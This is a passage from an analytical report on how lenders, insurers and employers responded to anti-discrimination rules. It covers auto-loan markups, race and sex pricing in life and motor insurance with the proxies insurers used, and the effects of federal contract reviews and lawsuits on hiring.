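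The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. A fall of 49 basis points is more than twice the average markup gap of 21 that Lanning found for Black borrowers, even though he attributed almost all of the difference in rates on indirect loans to markups. The samples differ, since Butler and colleagues studied only people with mortgages and included loans made directly by banks. They also had only about 700 loans to minority borrowers a year, so the yearly estimates are imprecise. The published version, *Racial Disparities in the Auto Loan Market* (Butler, Mayer and Weston, 2023), keeps the estimate of about 60% but describes the gap as "unexplained racial differences" rather than discrimination.

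### The dispute over inferred race

The regulators inferred race using a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. It starts with the share of people with the borrower's surname who belong to each racial group, then adjusts for the racial makeup of the borrower's neighbourhood. The result is a probability, such as a 70% chance that the borrower is Black. Dealertrack, which supplies software to car dealers, argues in a compliance guide that the method overstates the number of minority borrowers. Critics also say that the regulators ignored legitimate reasons for different markups, such as a dealer cutting the rate to beat a rival's offer.

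Lanning used the same method and accepts that it can miscount. The method assumes that borrowers resemble the general population, which is a poor assumption for mortgages because minority households are less likely to have one. He argues that it is a better one for car loans, because more than 90% of households own a car and ownership rates are similar across groups.

The lenders' trade group, the American Financial Services Association (AFSA), commissioned its own study from the consultancy Charles River Associates. The consultants analysed nearly 4.3 million loans from 2012 and 2013 and concluded that differences in markups were "largely explained" once they adjusted for errors in the method and for market conditions. AFSA's *Disparities in Indirect Auto Loans* (2023) criticises Lanning for not making the same adjustments at the outset. It also misreports the gap he found for Black borrowers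 as 2.1 percentage points, ten times his actual figure.

Some of the consultants' adjustments are reasonable, such as comparing borrowers in the same city and separating new cars from used ones. But they also recommend leaving out loans with no markup, which white borrowers were more likely to get. Excluding those loans removes part of the gap the study was supposed to measure. Lanning then accounted for credit scores, the type of car and the terms of the sale, and the gap remained.

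Butler and colleagues took borrowers' race from mortgage applications, so errors in inferring race can't explain their results. The weakness of their sample is that people with mortgages tend to have better credit than other car buyers. The two methods are vulnerable to different errors, and both showed that minority borrowers paid more.

### The price of acting alone

The few lenders that adopted flat fees lost some business as a result. *Designing Dealer Compensation in the Auto-Loan Market* (Jiang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) examines three unnamed lenders that replaced markups with a fee of 3% of the loan in the mid-2010s. It compares about 180,000 loans from these lenders and their competitors in the ten weeks before and after each switch. Interest rates at the three lenders fell for borrowers with low credit scores and rose slightly for those with high scores. Yet the lenders lost market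 share among low-score borrowers and gained it among high-score borrowers.

The dealers were probably the reason, since they could earn more on borrowers with low scores by sending them to lenders that still allowed markups. The National Automobile Dealers Association had predicted something similar when BMO switched. A spokesman told American Banker, in *CFPB Lauds BMO Harris for Switch to Flat-Fee Pricing on Auto Loans*, that dealers would still choose which lender got a customer's business. This is the competitive problem described in the previous section, except that here the dealer moves the customer to another lender.

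Part of the loss came from the design of the fee. Jiang and colleagues estimated that a fixed sum per loan, instead of 3% of its value, would have given the three lenders a 4.4% larger market share. A 3% fee pays dealers little on small loans, and borrowers with small loans tended to be the ones dealers could charge a high markup through other lenders.

BMO's experience fits the study. The bank bought 12,000 to 15,000 car loans a month in the first half of 2014 and about 8,000 a month that summer, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, a legal blog. BMO denied that its flat fee caused the drop. Hoffman's *BMO Harris Revamps Flat-Rate Pricing After 3-Year Effort* reports that the bank's car lending fell from $3.4 billion in 2014 to $1.8 billion in 2016. In June 2017 BMO replaced its single 3% fee with fees of 1%, 3% and 5% that rose with the length of the loan. Dealers still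 couldn't set the rate, so BMO kept the main part of the measure while changing its terms to win back business. It introduced the new fees before the bureau changed leadership, which suggests that competition was the main reason.

### The lenders' response as the pressure eased

The bureau's director, Richard Cordray, left in November 2017, and President Trump appointed Mick Mulvaney as acting director. In December the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the 2013 bulletin was a rule that Congress could overturn. Around the end of January 2018, Mulvaney stripped the bureau's fair-lending office of its enforcement powers. Congress then voted to repeal the bulletin, and Trump signed the resolution on 21 May 2018. The bureau may not reissue a similar rule without a new law, but the repeal did not change the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

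BB&T restored dealer markups of up to two points on 14 March, almost ten weeks before Trump signed the resolution repealing the bulletin. Its chief executive, Kelly King, had told investors on 18 January that the bank would return to traditional pricing "very soon", and the bank notified dealers on 7 February. The bulletin was still formally in place, so the bank was probably responding to a lower chance of enforcement, or to its lost business, rather than to a change in the law.

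The bank's explanation changed too. In 2015 a spokesman called flat fees "a good long-term business decision" for consumers and dealers, and the bank didn't mention pressure from regulators, as Henry reports in *BB&T Switches to Flat Fees, Ending Dealer Markup as of July 1*. By 2018 King was telling investors that the CFPB had come in "with an iron club" and forced the change, a remark quoted in F&I and Showroom's *BB&T Switches Back to Markups as CFPB Shifts Away From Enforcement* (2018). He blamed the new pricing, along with a less profitable market, for the fall in car lending. As chief executive, King had reason to blame a regulator for lost business, but the timing of both switches supports his account. The 2015 statement alone would have made the move to flat fees look voluntary.

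Toyota's order was due to last three years but allowed for release after two if the company's markup gaps fell below an agreed target. The Department of Justice's *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order for Early Termination of Consent Order* (2018) reports that they did, and the parties agreed to end the order on 1 May 2018. Toyota said that it would then raise its markup limit from 1.25 points to 2 on loans of up to six years, and to 1.5 on seven-year loans. Hoffman's *Toyota to Raise Markup Caps Following Early Termination of CFPB Consent Order* quotes a spokesman as saying that this would keep the company "competitive in the marketplace". Toyota had met the target under the lower limit, so its gaps might not stay small under a higher one. The new limits were still below the 2.5 points Toyota had allowed before the order.

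Honda and Fifth Third had not said what they would do when their orders ended (Honda's in July 2020, Fifth Third's in September 2018), according to F&I and Showroom's *Trump Signs Repeal of CFPB's Dealer Participation Guidance* (2018). Neither appears to have announced a decision since, so it is unclear whether they kept the lower limits. The effect of the reversals on borrowers is also unclear, because Butler and colleagues' data end in 2017.

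## How insurers stopped pricing by race and by sex

American life insurers changed more slowly than car lenders, but their change has lasted. Car lenders began to undo their limits on markups within months of the regulator losing interest. From 1881 the largest life insurers gave Black customers less cover for the same money, and most stopped doing so on new policies between 1948 and the mid-1960s. In *Racial Discrimination in Life Insurance* (2022), Gale, Logue and colleagues wrote that they knew of no American life insurer that still used race openly, although many states allowed it. European insurers stopped pricing by sex on a single day in December 2012, after a court ended their exemption from a ban.

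### Burial insurance and the cut of 1881

In the 1870s Prudential, Metropolitan Life (now MetLife) and John Hancock began selling small life policies to working-class families. An agent visited each week to collect a few cents per person, and the policy paid for a last illness and a funeral. Insurers called this industrial insurance, and by 1905 the three companies had about 95% of the market.

At first Prudential and MetLife charged Black and white customers the same. In March 1881 Prudential told its agents that Black adults would get one-third less cover for the same weekly premium and that Black children would pay more for the same cover. Black adults therefore paid 50% more per dollar of cover. MetLife made the same one-third cut later that year. *Ending Jim Crow Life Insurance Rates* (Heen 2009) reconstructs this history from company records, state investigations and civil rights archives.

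Prudential gave "excessive mortality" as its reason, and the difference in death rates was real. In a MetLife study of its own customers from 1911 to 1916, Black men aged 15 to 24 died at more than twice the rate of white men of that age. At ages 35 to 44 the difference was 20%. But white men aged 35 to 44 died at a rate 72% higher than white women of the same age, and the companies did not charge men more than women for industrial policies. An insurer that wanted only accurate prices had as much reason to price by sex as by race. Heen concludes that the companies treated white men as the norm and turned an older racial hierarchy into a set of risk classes. Giving up race-based prices did make their pricing less accurate, but accuracy can't be the whole reason they had charged those prices.

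### State bans and the ways round them

Massachusetts banned race-based life insurance prices in 1884. Its law also forbade lower payouts and required a company that turned down a Black applicant to supply, on request, a doctor's certificate stating that race was not the reason. Connecticut, Ohio, New York, Michigan and Minnesota passed similar laws by 1895.

No such law could make a company look for Black customers. The insurers told their agents to stop selling to Black people in Massachusetts, and Prudential later stopped soliciting them anywhere. John Hancock paid its agents no commission on policies for Black customers and did not seek their business until about 1953. Of the roughly 70 million industrial policies it sold up to 1967, only about 550,000 went to Black customers. Black-owned companies such as North Carolina Mutual, founded in 1898, emerged to serve the people the large insurers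 avoided.

MetLife instead went back to equal rates in 1894, on condition that every Black applicant pass a full medical examination, and resumed selling in the states with bans. In 1907 new mortality figures led it to create separate "substandard" plans. Agents received no commission if a Black customer bought a standard policy. New York outlawed unequal commissions in 1935, so MetLife stopped soliciting Black New Yorkers and handed their accounts to collectors who had no authority to sell insurance. Outside New York, until at least 1949, its agents earned a fifth of the normal commission when they sold a larger, "ordinary" policy to a Black customer.

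In *The Requirements of Risk*, Bouk calls the northern laws a shallow victory because insurers kept their argument that different risks require different treatment, and built up a large body of statistics on Black mortality to support it.

MetLife's managers knew they were running a legal risk. Deseret News' *A History of Bias by MetLife* describes a 1940 internal study, which emerged in a later lawsuit, of what the company might owe if courts found it had broken the laws of seven states. Refunds alone could have come to $120 million. The company kept its separate plans for another eight years because nobody in 1940 was close to forcing it to pay.

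### How the separate tables ended

In 1947 a union of office workers wrote to MetLife, the NAACP and insurance commissioners around the country about the company's treatment of Black applicants. In 1948 MetLife abolished its substandard industrial plans for new customers. It also raised future death benefits on existing policies to equal levels.

The rest of the industry changed its pricing together. Around 1960 New York's insurance superintendent, who chaired a committee of state regulators, asked actuaries from six companies to help prepare a new mortality table for industrial insurance. They produced a single table with enough margin to cover Black and white customers together, and the regulators approved it. In a 1988 survey by the state regulators' association, 52 of 2,753 life insurers said they had ever charged race-based premiums, and most of those said they had stopped issuing such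 policies by the mid-1960s.

Those answers deserve some suspicion. In 1987 a MetLife vice president swore to Delaware's regulators that the company had not charged racially discriminatory premiums since the late 1800s, although it had sold substandard plans until 1948.

The 1948 change was also narrower than it looked. Shortly before it took effect, MetLife's chief actuary wrote that the volume of business on Black lives "should not be allowed to increase". The company introduced extra forms for mostly non-white neighbourhoods, and another actuary, Edward Lew, wanted the questions worded so that the answers would more often justify a refusal. In 1960 MetLife introduced two lines of ordinary policies, one costing about a third more than the other per $1,000 of cover. In 1961 non-white customers bought more than 16% of the more expensive line and less than 6% of the cheaper one. Agents had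 to order a detailed background report on every non-white applicant for the cheaper line, but on white applicants only at certain ages or for certain amounts.

New York and New Jersey barred insurers from recording race in 1966. By then MetLife had a substitute ready, called area underwriting. The company mapped dozens of cities and required a background report on anyone who applied from a listed neighbourhood. The Manhattan map listed 108 neighbourhoods, and three-fifths of their residents were non-white or Puerto Rican. The researcher who drew the map said he had used housing quality and the number of unskilled workers, not race. Yet he attached tables of each district's racial makeup, and MetLife had begun planning the method after Lew warned in 1959 about the rising Black population of large cities. By the early 1970s MetLife was using it in more than 90 cities.

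Occupation could serve the same purpose. Gale and colleagues describe a list of jobs that MetLife classed as dangerous and charged higher premiums for. The list included bellhops, porters and hotel housekeepers. Black workers held most of these jobs, and the work was not dangerous.

MetLife's actuaries had considered finding out how each applicant actually lived instead of relying on race. By the 1940s they accepted that poverty might explain the shorter lives of Black customers, but they kept using race as a proxy. An agent could record it at no cost, and it captured low incomes and poor jobs in what a 1950 report called "a simple, inexpensive way". When the law barred the company from using race, it looked for the next cheapest proxy.

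### Why the industry changed

The early state laws alone can't explain the change. By 1948 they had existed for more than 60 years, and insurers had responded to each one by withdrawing or changing their methods. A law in one state also left insurers free to continue the practice in other states.

A narrowing gap in death rates is a more plausible explanation, since it would have made it cheaper for insurers to charge both races the same price. Gale and colleagues think it was probably part of the cause. At the start of the twentieth century white Americans could expect to live 14.6 years longer than non-white Americans, and by 2001 the gap between white and Black Americans was about six years. However, the gap that mattered to insurers in 1948 had hardly closed. A 1939 report to the state regulators put the death rate of Black industrial policyholders 83% above that of white ones. Both groups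 had been living longer for 13 years, but the ratio of their death rates had stayed about the same.

Some rough arithmetic gives an idea of what equal prices cost. Suppose claims come to $100 for every white customer and $183 for every Black customer, and one customer in eight is Black, which was the share at MetLife in the 1910s. A single price has to cover the average:

(7 × $100 + 1 × $183) / 8 = $110.38

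Under a single price, Black customers would pay about 40% less than under separate prices, and white customers about 10% more. A rival that sold only to white people could then undercut the company.

White customers did not see such an increase, because the old industrial table was based on deaths from 1896 to 1906, and people lived much longer by the 1940s. When MetLife moved to a new table, its single rate was lower than either of the old ones, so equal treatment meant a smaller price cut for white customers. Heen regards this leeway as important. A company can more easily accept a fairness measure when its costs are falling anyway, because nobody has to pay more than before.

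The decline of door-to-door insurance came too late to cause the change, since the three large companies stopped selling new industrial policies only in the late 1960s. But it helps explain why none of them went back to pricing by race. Black families' incomes had risen, the companies wanted to sell them larger policies, and by 1970 white-owned insurers were competing for Black customers and Black sales staff. The companies that kept the door-to-door business were mostly small and southern, and several of them kept separate rates into the 1970s or early 1980s.

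Pressure from civil rights groups fits the timing better. In 1938 the NAACP publicised MetLife's withdrawal from Black neighbourhoods in New York, and newspapers took up the story. The union's campaign came a year before the company equalised its benefits. Heen also points to a change in scientific opinion. In 1896 Frederick Hoffman, Prudential's statistician, had attributed Black mortality to inborn racial traits, a view that helped insurers present their prices as natural. American scientists began to reject it publicly in 1938, and UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and science, did so in a 1950 statement. Charging Black customers more was much harder to defend if segregation and poverty were shortening their lives.

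This argument was central to a Wisconsin case. The state ran its own life insurance fund, and in 1949 its commissioner refused to insure James Rancher, a Black student, because the commissioner classed all non-white people as substandard risks. Professors testified that living conditions explained the difference in death rates. In 1953 the state's supreme court ruled that the fund had to assess Rancher as an individual, but the ruling did not apply to private companies.

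Heen's account is persuasive about the industry but less so about the convictions of MetLife's managers. Their memos from 1947 to 1965 show that they accepted equal prices and then tried to limit how many Black customers would get them. They gave up the visible practice, which protesters could name, and kept the less visible ones, as one would expect from a company protecting its reputation. The joint table of the early 1960s allowed every insurer to adopt equal prices at once, with the regulators' approval, which no protest could have achieved. McGlamery (2009), in *Race Based Underwriting and the Death of Burial Insurance*, weighs law, social pressure, the mortality gap and the growth of group insurance, and also finds that none of them is enough alone.

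### The settlements over old policies

Many companies that stopped selling race-priced policies went on collecting the higher premiums on policies they had already sold. In the 1988 survey, 22 insurers said they were still doing so. In 2000, Florida's insurance commissioner ordered one of them, American General, to stop. Some of its Black customers were still paying up to a third more than white customers for the same cover. The company agreed within two months to pay $206 million.

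New York's regulators then told every life insurer in the state to search its records. At MetLife, they reviewed more than 750,000 pages, according to the Oregon Division of Financial Regulation's *Regulatory Settlement Agreement*. In August 2002 the company settled with the regulators and with policyholders who had sued, without admitting wrongdoing. The New York department valued the compensation at about $160 million, according to ThinkAdvisor's *MetLife to Settle Race Based Practices Case* (2002). The policies dated back to 1901, and there were an estimated 1.8 million of them, according to ThinkAdvisor's *MetLife to Pay for Minority Overcharges in Missouri* (2002). MetLife had feared in 1940 that refunds would cost $120 million, or about $1.5 billion in 2001 dollars, so waiting cost it far less than paying then would have.

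Heen calls the lawsuits a "mop-up" operation, and the dates support this. The lawsuits made companies repair old policies decades after they had stopped selling new ones on those terms. A company that changes under public pressure has reason to fix what new customers can see, but most people with old burial policies had no idea that anyone else paid less.

Life insurers still don't price by race, although the law against it is patchy. As of 2012, only 17 of the 51 American jurisdictions explicitly banned or limited the use of race in life insurance prices. A federal statute of 1866 forbids racial discrimination in contracts, but in *Guidry v. Pellerin Life Insurance Company* (2005) a court held that no law stopped a life insurer from using race. Gale and colleagues also found that in 2014, after adjusting for income, age and similar characteristics, Black people were 3.75 percentage points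 more likely than white people to have life insurance, and the difference was about the same in states with strong and weak laws. This comparison doesn't measure prices or the size of policies. Still, it is consistent with insurers no longer needing a statute to keep them from pricing by race, perhaps because any insurer that started again would quickly draw press coverage.

### Europe's ban on pricing by sex

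The Supreme Court ended pricing by sex for workplace pensions and similar benefits in 1978 and 1983, but American insurers still commonly price by sex outside the workplace. Heen (2014), in *Nondiscrimination in Insurance*, points out that they now defend the practice with the same nineteenth-century idea of "equity" that they once used to defend pricing by race.

The European Union tried to end pricing by sex in 2004 with a directive on equal treatment of men and women in goods and services. For new contracts from 21 December 2007, insurers were not to set different premiums or benefits because of sex. But the directive let each country opt out for types of insurance where sex was a determining factor in the risk and accurate statistics supported its use. Every national legislature used the opt-out for life products. Like the Massachusetts law of 1884, the directive left insurers a lawful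 way to continue, this time through opt-outs granted by national governments.

Test-Achats, a Belgian consumers' association, challenged Belgium's opt-out in court. On 1 March 2011 the European Court of Justice struck down the opt-out for the whole Union, reasoning that an opt-out with no end date defeated the directive's aim of equal treatment. The court did not dispute that women live longer or that young men crash more often. It gave insurers until 21 December 2012 to change their prices for new customers.

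The deadline applied to every insurer at once, which mattered because margins were thin. German insurers collected €20.9 billion in compulsory motor premiums in 2011 and paid out €20.4 billion, or about 98%, in claims. An insurer that alone stopped pricing by sex would have had almost no profit to offset the loss of its safer customers.

### What happened to prices

Before the ban, the consultancy Oxera forecast its effects in a study for Insurance Europe, the industry's trade association. It expected the price of term life insurance, which pays out only if the customer dies within a set period, to rise by about 30% or more for women aged 40, and the price of motor insurance to rise by about 11% or more for women aged 20. The industry opposed the ban and paid for the study, so it had an interest in high estimates.

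Oxera's *'Equality' in insurance pricing* (2013) uses the three cheapest quotes for a typical customer on price comparison websites, collected in early December 2012 and again at the end of the month.

| Product | Forecast for women | Quotes after the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Term life | Up about 30% or more at age 40 | New price close to the old male price in most places; slightly above it in the UK |
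| Motor, young drivers | Up about 11% or more at age 20 | Women paid more in Germany, Italy and the UK |

The forecast was right about the direction. British women lost their entire discount on term life insurance and men's prices did not fall, although interest rates or other costs may have changed in the same weeks. The new price was close to the old price for men because most customers were men, who therefore accounted for most of the deaths it had to cover.

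The evidence that the ban made cover more expensive overall is weaker for motor insurance. Prices rose for both sexes in Italy, but the average fell in the UK because young men's premiums dropped by more than young women's rose. Oxera found no clear evidence of extra costs, and every product stayed on sale to men and women of all ages. The price comparisons rest on a few quotes for one hypothetical customer over three weeks, so they can't settle the question. Oxera also mentions that the British consumer magazine *Which?* found large increases for young drivers.

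### Other variables that stand in for sex

An insurer that may no longer use sex in pricing can still use variables correlated with it. Young men, for example, tend to drive more powerful cars than young women. If the insurer removes sex from its pricing formula and refits the formula to the same data, the weight on engine power rises because engine power now partly stands in for sex.

Suppose the old premium is €300, plus €2 for each kilowatt of engine power, plus €100 for men. Half the drivers are men. Men's cars average 80 kilowatts and women's average 60, and within each sex, engine power typically differs from that sex's average by about 20 kilowatts. To stop pricing by sex, the insurer can keep the €2 charge per kilowatt and replace the €100 charge for men with €50 for everyone, or it can refit the formula without sex, which raises the charge per kilowatt to €3.

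| Pricing method | Average man | Average woman | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old formula with sex | €560 | €420 | €140 |
| Sex removed, other weights kept | €510 | €470 | €40 |
| Sex removed, formula refitted | €520 | €460 | €60 |

Men pay €40 more than women because they have more powerful cars. The refitted formula adds another €20 by using engine power as a proxy for being male. Removing sex could have narrowed the gap by €100, so refitting has reversed a fifth of that effect.

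Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler (2014), in *How do unisex rating regulations affect gender differences in insurance premiums?*, applied this comparison to a German motor insurer. They used its 2011 contracts for compulsory liability cover, about 24,600 with men and 13,100 with women, and kept only those with a single driver. They first tried to predict accidents directly, but one year of claims from one company was too little data, so they worked out the insurer's formula from its prices. They used the driver's age and sex, the car, the region, the distance driven, accident record and other details. Their best version of the formula explained 84% of the variation in premiums.

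Men aged 21 to 25 paid about €129 a year more than comparable women. There was almost no difference between ages 26 and 65, and women aged 71 to 75 paid about €37 more than men. The researchers then removed sex in both ways. The method that keeps the other weights fixed comes from the economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor, and it is the benchmark for a price without proxies.

The two methods gave almost identical prices for most drivers. Prices differed for the young and the old, most of all for young women, who paid less under the refitted formula than under the benchmark. Engine power is a likely reason. Its correlation with sex was strongest, at about 0.31, among drivers aged 21 to 25. In that group, men's cars averaged 78 kilowatts and women's 59. In the researchers' simulations, a correlation of 0.6 brought back about 30% of the original gap.

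Removing sex from the formula only slightly lowered the correlation between its predictions and the old prices, from 0.838 to 0.836. Aseervatham and colleagues take this as evidence that other variables easily absorb the effect of sex. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because sex made little difference to most drivers' prices in the first place, so a formula without it would fit well even if no other variable stood in for it. Their finding about young drivers is firmer because it rests on the direct comparison. They also note that an insurer could strengthen the proxies at little cost by letting the weight on each variable change with the driver's age.

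The study models the ban and does not measure prices after it, so it can't establish what this insurer did. But the insurer had a clear incentive to use the refitted formula, because it predicts better than the benchmark, and the benchmark requires the insurer to keep collecting data about sex in order to remove its influence. The European Commission's guidelines allow a factor that correlates with sex as long as it is a true risk factor in its own right. The rules therefore let insurers choose the cheaper way to comply over the more thorough one.

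Some British insurers responded to the ban by investing more in telematics, which measures how individuals drive. A box in the car records how fast the driver brakes and corners, and when and where the car is on the road. Careful young drivers of either sex could then earn a lower price. Oxera points out that insurers had used sex largely because recording actual driving cost too much, and that the ban gave them more reason to record it. Young men would probably still pay more on average, but telematics, unlike MetLife's neighbourhood maps, gives drivers a way to change their price.

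### Bans in American states

In the United States, Montana and Michigan had already introduced unisex car insurance in the 1980s. Aseervatham and colleagues cite two studies from that decade, one by an insurance research council, which found that premiums rose afterwards. States that now bar insurers from using sex to price car insurance include Hawaii, Massachusetts, Michigan, North Carolina, Pennsylvania and California, whose regulation took effect in 2019.

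Like the European ban, these bind every company that sells in the market. A car insurer can't easily respond as the life insurers did in 1884, because the law requires most drivers to have insurance, and men and women live in the same households. To avoid the ban, it would have to leave the state or find proxies for sex.

### An agreement on genetic tests

In October 2001 the Association of British Insurers announced a moratorium on life insurers' use of genetic test results, though no statute or court ruling required it. Members of Parliament and the government's advisers on genetics had been pressing for limits on that use, and legislation was a real possibility. The government and the association renewed the arrangement several times, and in 2018 they replaced it with an open-ended Code on Genetic Testing and Insurance.

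The agreement concerns predictive tests, which look for a gene variant in a person who has no symptoms. Insurers that sign it may not press anyone to take such a test, and may not ask for or use the result. The one exception is Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disorder, and only for life cover above £500,000. Insurers may still ask about family history and use tests that diagnose an existing illness.

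Insurers gave up less because they can still use family history. A person whose parent had Huntington's has a 50% chance of carrying the variant, and an insurer can charge for that risk without seeing a test. It can't charge more if a test shows that the person is a carrier. Someone with a reassuring result may disclose it and ask for a lower price, so the insurer's loss comes from carriers who don't disclose theirs. The £500,000 limit protects insurers from the largest of these losses, because a carrier can't hide the result and buy a policy above that amount.

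The insurers therefore gave up some accuracy in pricing, but they acted together and on terms they had helped to set. They had reason to avoid a law, since Parliament might have allowed fewer exceptions.

Evidence that insurers have kept to the agreement comes mainly from the association, which collects compliance reports from its members each year. An insurer would struggle to break the main rule in secret, because it would have to ask applicants the forbidden question. An underwriter who noticed a test result in a doctor's letter and quietly used it would be much harder to catch. The government has also kept the option of legislating, so the pressure that produced the agreement in 2001 has continued.

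## Inspections, lawsuits and federal contracts in hiring

Europe's ban on pricing by sex covered every insurer from the same day, so researchers had no exempt insurers to compare them with. Pressure on American employers varied more. Some took federal contracts with conditions on hiring, some were inspected, some were sued, and many experienced none of these. Economists and sociologists have used these differences to measure what each kind of pressure achieved and what happened once it ended.

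Much of the evidence comes from the EEO-1, a form that larger private employers file every year with the EEOC. It gives the number of workers of each race and sex in nine broad job categories. The form doesn't cover job performance, so researchers can use it to measure changes in who got jobs but not what those changes cost. The best evidence on cost comes from a way of scoring employment tests that federal officials introduced in 1980 and Congress banned in 1991.

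### The conditions attached to federal contracts

President Johnson's Executive Order 11246 of 1965 required federal contractors to take "affirmative action" to prevent discrimination. As Miller (2017) describes in *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action*, a company with at least 50 employees and a federal contract worth $50,000 or more had to write an annual plan for each of its workplaces, including those that did no government work. The plan had to compare the shares of minorities and women in each group of jobs with their shares among qualified people in the area, and set goals and timetables for closing any gaps. The Labor Department estimated that companies with these obligations employed about a quarter of American workers.

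The Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs, part of the Labor Department, enforced the order through compliance reviews. Officers read an employer's plan and staffing records, and sometimes visited to inspect its personnel files. If they found a serious violation, the office negotiated an agreement, which could require back pay and changes to recruitment, hiring and promotion. (New York City's recent law on automated hiring tools, by contrast, requires an audit but no change in whom an employer hires.)

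The heaviest penalty was debarment, a ban on federal contracts, and the office rarely used it. By 2001 it had debarred only 43 companies, although more than 500,000 had held contracts since 1972. About 60% of the 43 later won reinstatement. Even in 2004, an unusually busy year, the office reviewed only about 1% of covered workplaces. A company that multiplied the chance of debarment by its cost would have found little reason to change its hiring, unless government work was most of its business.

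### Compliance reviews compared with lawsuits

Kalev and Dobbin (2006), in *Enforcement of Civil Rights Law in Private Workplaces*, compared the effects of compliance reviews and lawsuits on who became a manager. In 2002 interviewers asked managers at 833 workplaces when the workplace had its first compliance review and its first discrimination lawsuit. Kalev and Dobbin matched the answers for 814 workplaces to EEO-1 forms going back as far as 1971. About a third of the workplaces had been reviewed, and two-thirds had faced a lawsuit.

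Management was becoming more diverse regardless of enforcement. Over the period, white men's share of management jobs at the average workplace fell from 82% to 61%, while white women's rose from 15% to 26%, Black women's from 0.4% to 2.0% and Black men's from 1.3% to 3.1%. To separate the effect of enforcement from these trends, Kalev and Dobbin compared each workplace before and after its first review or lawsuit, and subtracted the changes that affected all workplaces in the same year. They also adjusted for workplace size, the local workforce, personnel policies and other characteristics that changed over time.

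They measured effects on the odds that a manager belonged to a particular group, meaning the group's share of management jobs divided by everyone else's. A first review in the 1970s raised white women's odds by 34% on average, which would increase a 15% share to about 19%. A first review in the 1980s would increase the same share only to about 16%.

Early reviews also had longer-lasting effects. The table gives the change in each group's odds in 1971–1980, 1981–1992 and 1993–2002. An asterisk marks an estimate that isn't statistically significant at the 5% level.

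| First review | Group | Effect in the 1970s | Effect in the 1980s | Effect in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | White women | +29% | +33% | +37% |
| 1970s | Black women | +11%* | +19% | +30% |
| 1970s | Black men | +25% | +26% | +24% |
| 1980s | White women | | +13% | +5%* |
| 1980s | Black women | | −2%* | 0%* |
| 1980s | Black men | | +6% | +2%* |

These estimates exclude the effect of repeat reviews, so an employer first reviewed in 1975 would still have had more women and Black men in management 20 years later even if no officer had returned. First reviews in the 1990s had no detectable effect.

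Under President Reagan, the office carried out more reviews with half the staff, but it asked less of employers. The number of workers who received back pay fell from 4,336 in 1980 to 499 in 1986, and debarments fell from 13 in 1977–1980 to four in 1981–1985. In a 1991 survey cited by Kalev and Dobbin, Ronald Edwards found that managers responded more to the severity of a penalty than to the likelihood of getting caught.

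Lawsuits had weaker effects, which depended on employers being sued repeatedly. One lawsuit raised white women's odds by about 9% and had almost no effect on the odds of Black men or Black women. But employers that were sued usually faced more than one lawsuit, with a median of six. Six lawsuits raised the odds by about 18% for white women, 11% for Black women and 9% for Black men. Workplaces first sued in the 1980s had fewer Black managers in the 1990s than their other lawsuits would predict. One possible reason is that lawsuits were increasingly about firing, which gives employers a reason not to hire people who might sue if dismissed.

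Kalev and Dobbin attribute the difference to routines. In their view, officers in the 1970s made employers change how they recruited and promoted people, and the new procedures stayed in place. But a lawsuit makes discrimination more expensive for a while, and employers often concentrate on winning the case. They summarise research by Skaggs on supermarkets from 1983 to 1998, which found that women's share of management at supermarkets that were sued fell again after a settlement or award.

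Other factors could explain the strong effects of the early reviews. Employers in the 1970s had more obvious discrimination to correct, so any pressure might have achieved more then. That should have helped early lawsuits too, but first lawsuits in the 1970s had no detectable effect. The officers also didn't choose workplaces at random. Comparing each workplace with itself over time removes lasting differences between employers, but officers could have reviewed an employer just as it was changing for other reasons.

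The data also have weaknesses. Of the managers who reported a review, 18% couldn't date the first one, and 32% of those who reported a lawsuit couldn't date theirs, so Kalev and Dobbin estimated the missing dates. Leaving these workplaces out didn't change the results. Workplaces first reviewed in the 1970s account for fewer than 5% of the yearly observations, and the sample includes only workplaces that survived until 1999. The evidence that the early gains lasted is therefore stronger than the evidence for their exact size.

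### When the contract ends

A contract is a more voluntary form of pressure than a lawsuit, because an employer accepts its conditions in return for business and can escape them by giving up that business. Companies often gained and lost contracts, so Miller could study what happened in both cases.

Miller used EEO-1 forms for 1978 to 2004 from metropolitan areas where Black people made up at least 5% of the working-age population. The main sample has 36,030 workplaces that weren't federal contractors when they first filed a form, later became contractors, and then stopped. Miller tracked the Black share of their staff for six years before and after the year they started or stopped being contractors, and compared them with about 161,700 workplaces that never had a contract.

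Before workplaces got their first federal contract, the Black share of their workers followed the same trend as at comparison workplaces. After the first contract, the share rose by about 0.18 percentage points a year relative to the comparison workplaces, and after five years it was about 0.8 points higher. The average Black share was 13.5%, so that gain means about 6% more Black workers. The share rose by another 0.8 points in the five years after the last contract ended. Miller found minimal effects on women's employment.

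Three facts count against the idea that employers kept this up in the hope of another contract. Future contractors looked no different from other employers before their first contract, but they would have looked different if companies believed that a larger Black share helped win one. Former contractors' chances of a new contract fell quickly, to about 8% per year after four years without one, while their Black share kept rising. The Black share also rose just as fast at workplaces that never won another contract as at those that did.

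Kurtulus (2015), in *The Impact of Affirmative Action on the Employment of Minorities and Women*, used the same forms and found a much smaller effect. Across more than 100,000 companies from 1973 to 2003, becoming a contractor raised Black women's share of staff by 0.041 percentage points and Black men's by 0.040, together about a tenth of Miller's five-year estimate. The gain for Black women was no longer detectable from the fourth year under contract. But Kurtulus found no fall in either group's share in the first two years after a contract ended, and Black women's share rose further.

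Both economists found that the gains outlasted the contracts, and this probably explains much of why they disagree about how large the gains were. Kurtulus compared each company's years under contract with its other years, including those after a contract, when the company's staff still reflected the contract's effects.

Suppose a company's workforce is 13% Black for five years. It then wins a federal contract, and the share rises by 0.16 points a year during the five years of the contract and the five years after it ends. The share at other companies does not change.

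| Period | Average Black share |
|---|---|
| Five years before the contract | 13.00% |
| Five years under contract | 13.48% |
| Five years after the contract | 14.28% |

The Black share averages 13.64% over the ten years without a contract, 0.16 points higher than under contract. A researcher who compared the two averages would conclude that the contract lowered the share, although by the end it had raised the share by 1.6 points. Miller avoided this problem by comparing workplaces that had ever been contractors with workplaces that never had.

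The same error may explain earlier findings that the order stopped working in the 1980s, since by then many supposed non-contractors were former contractors. It may also affect Kalev and Dobbin's finding that, after accounting for reviews, holding a contract did not bring more women or Black men into management, because they counted employers as contractors only while the contract lasted.

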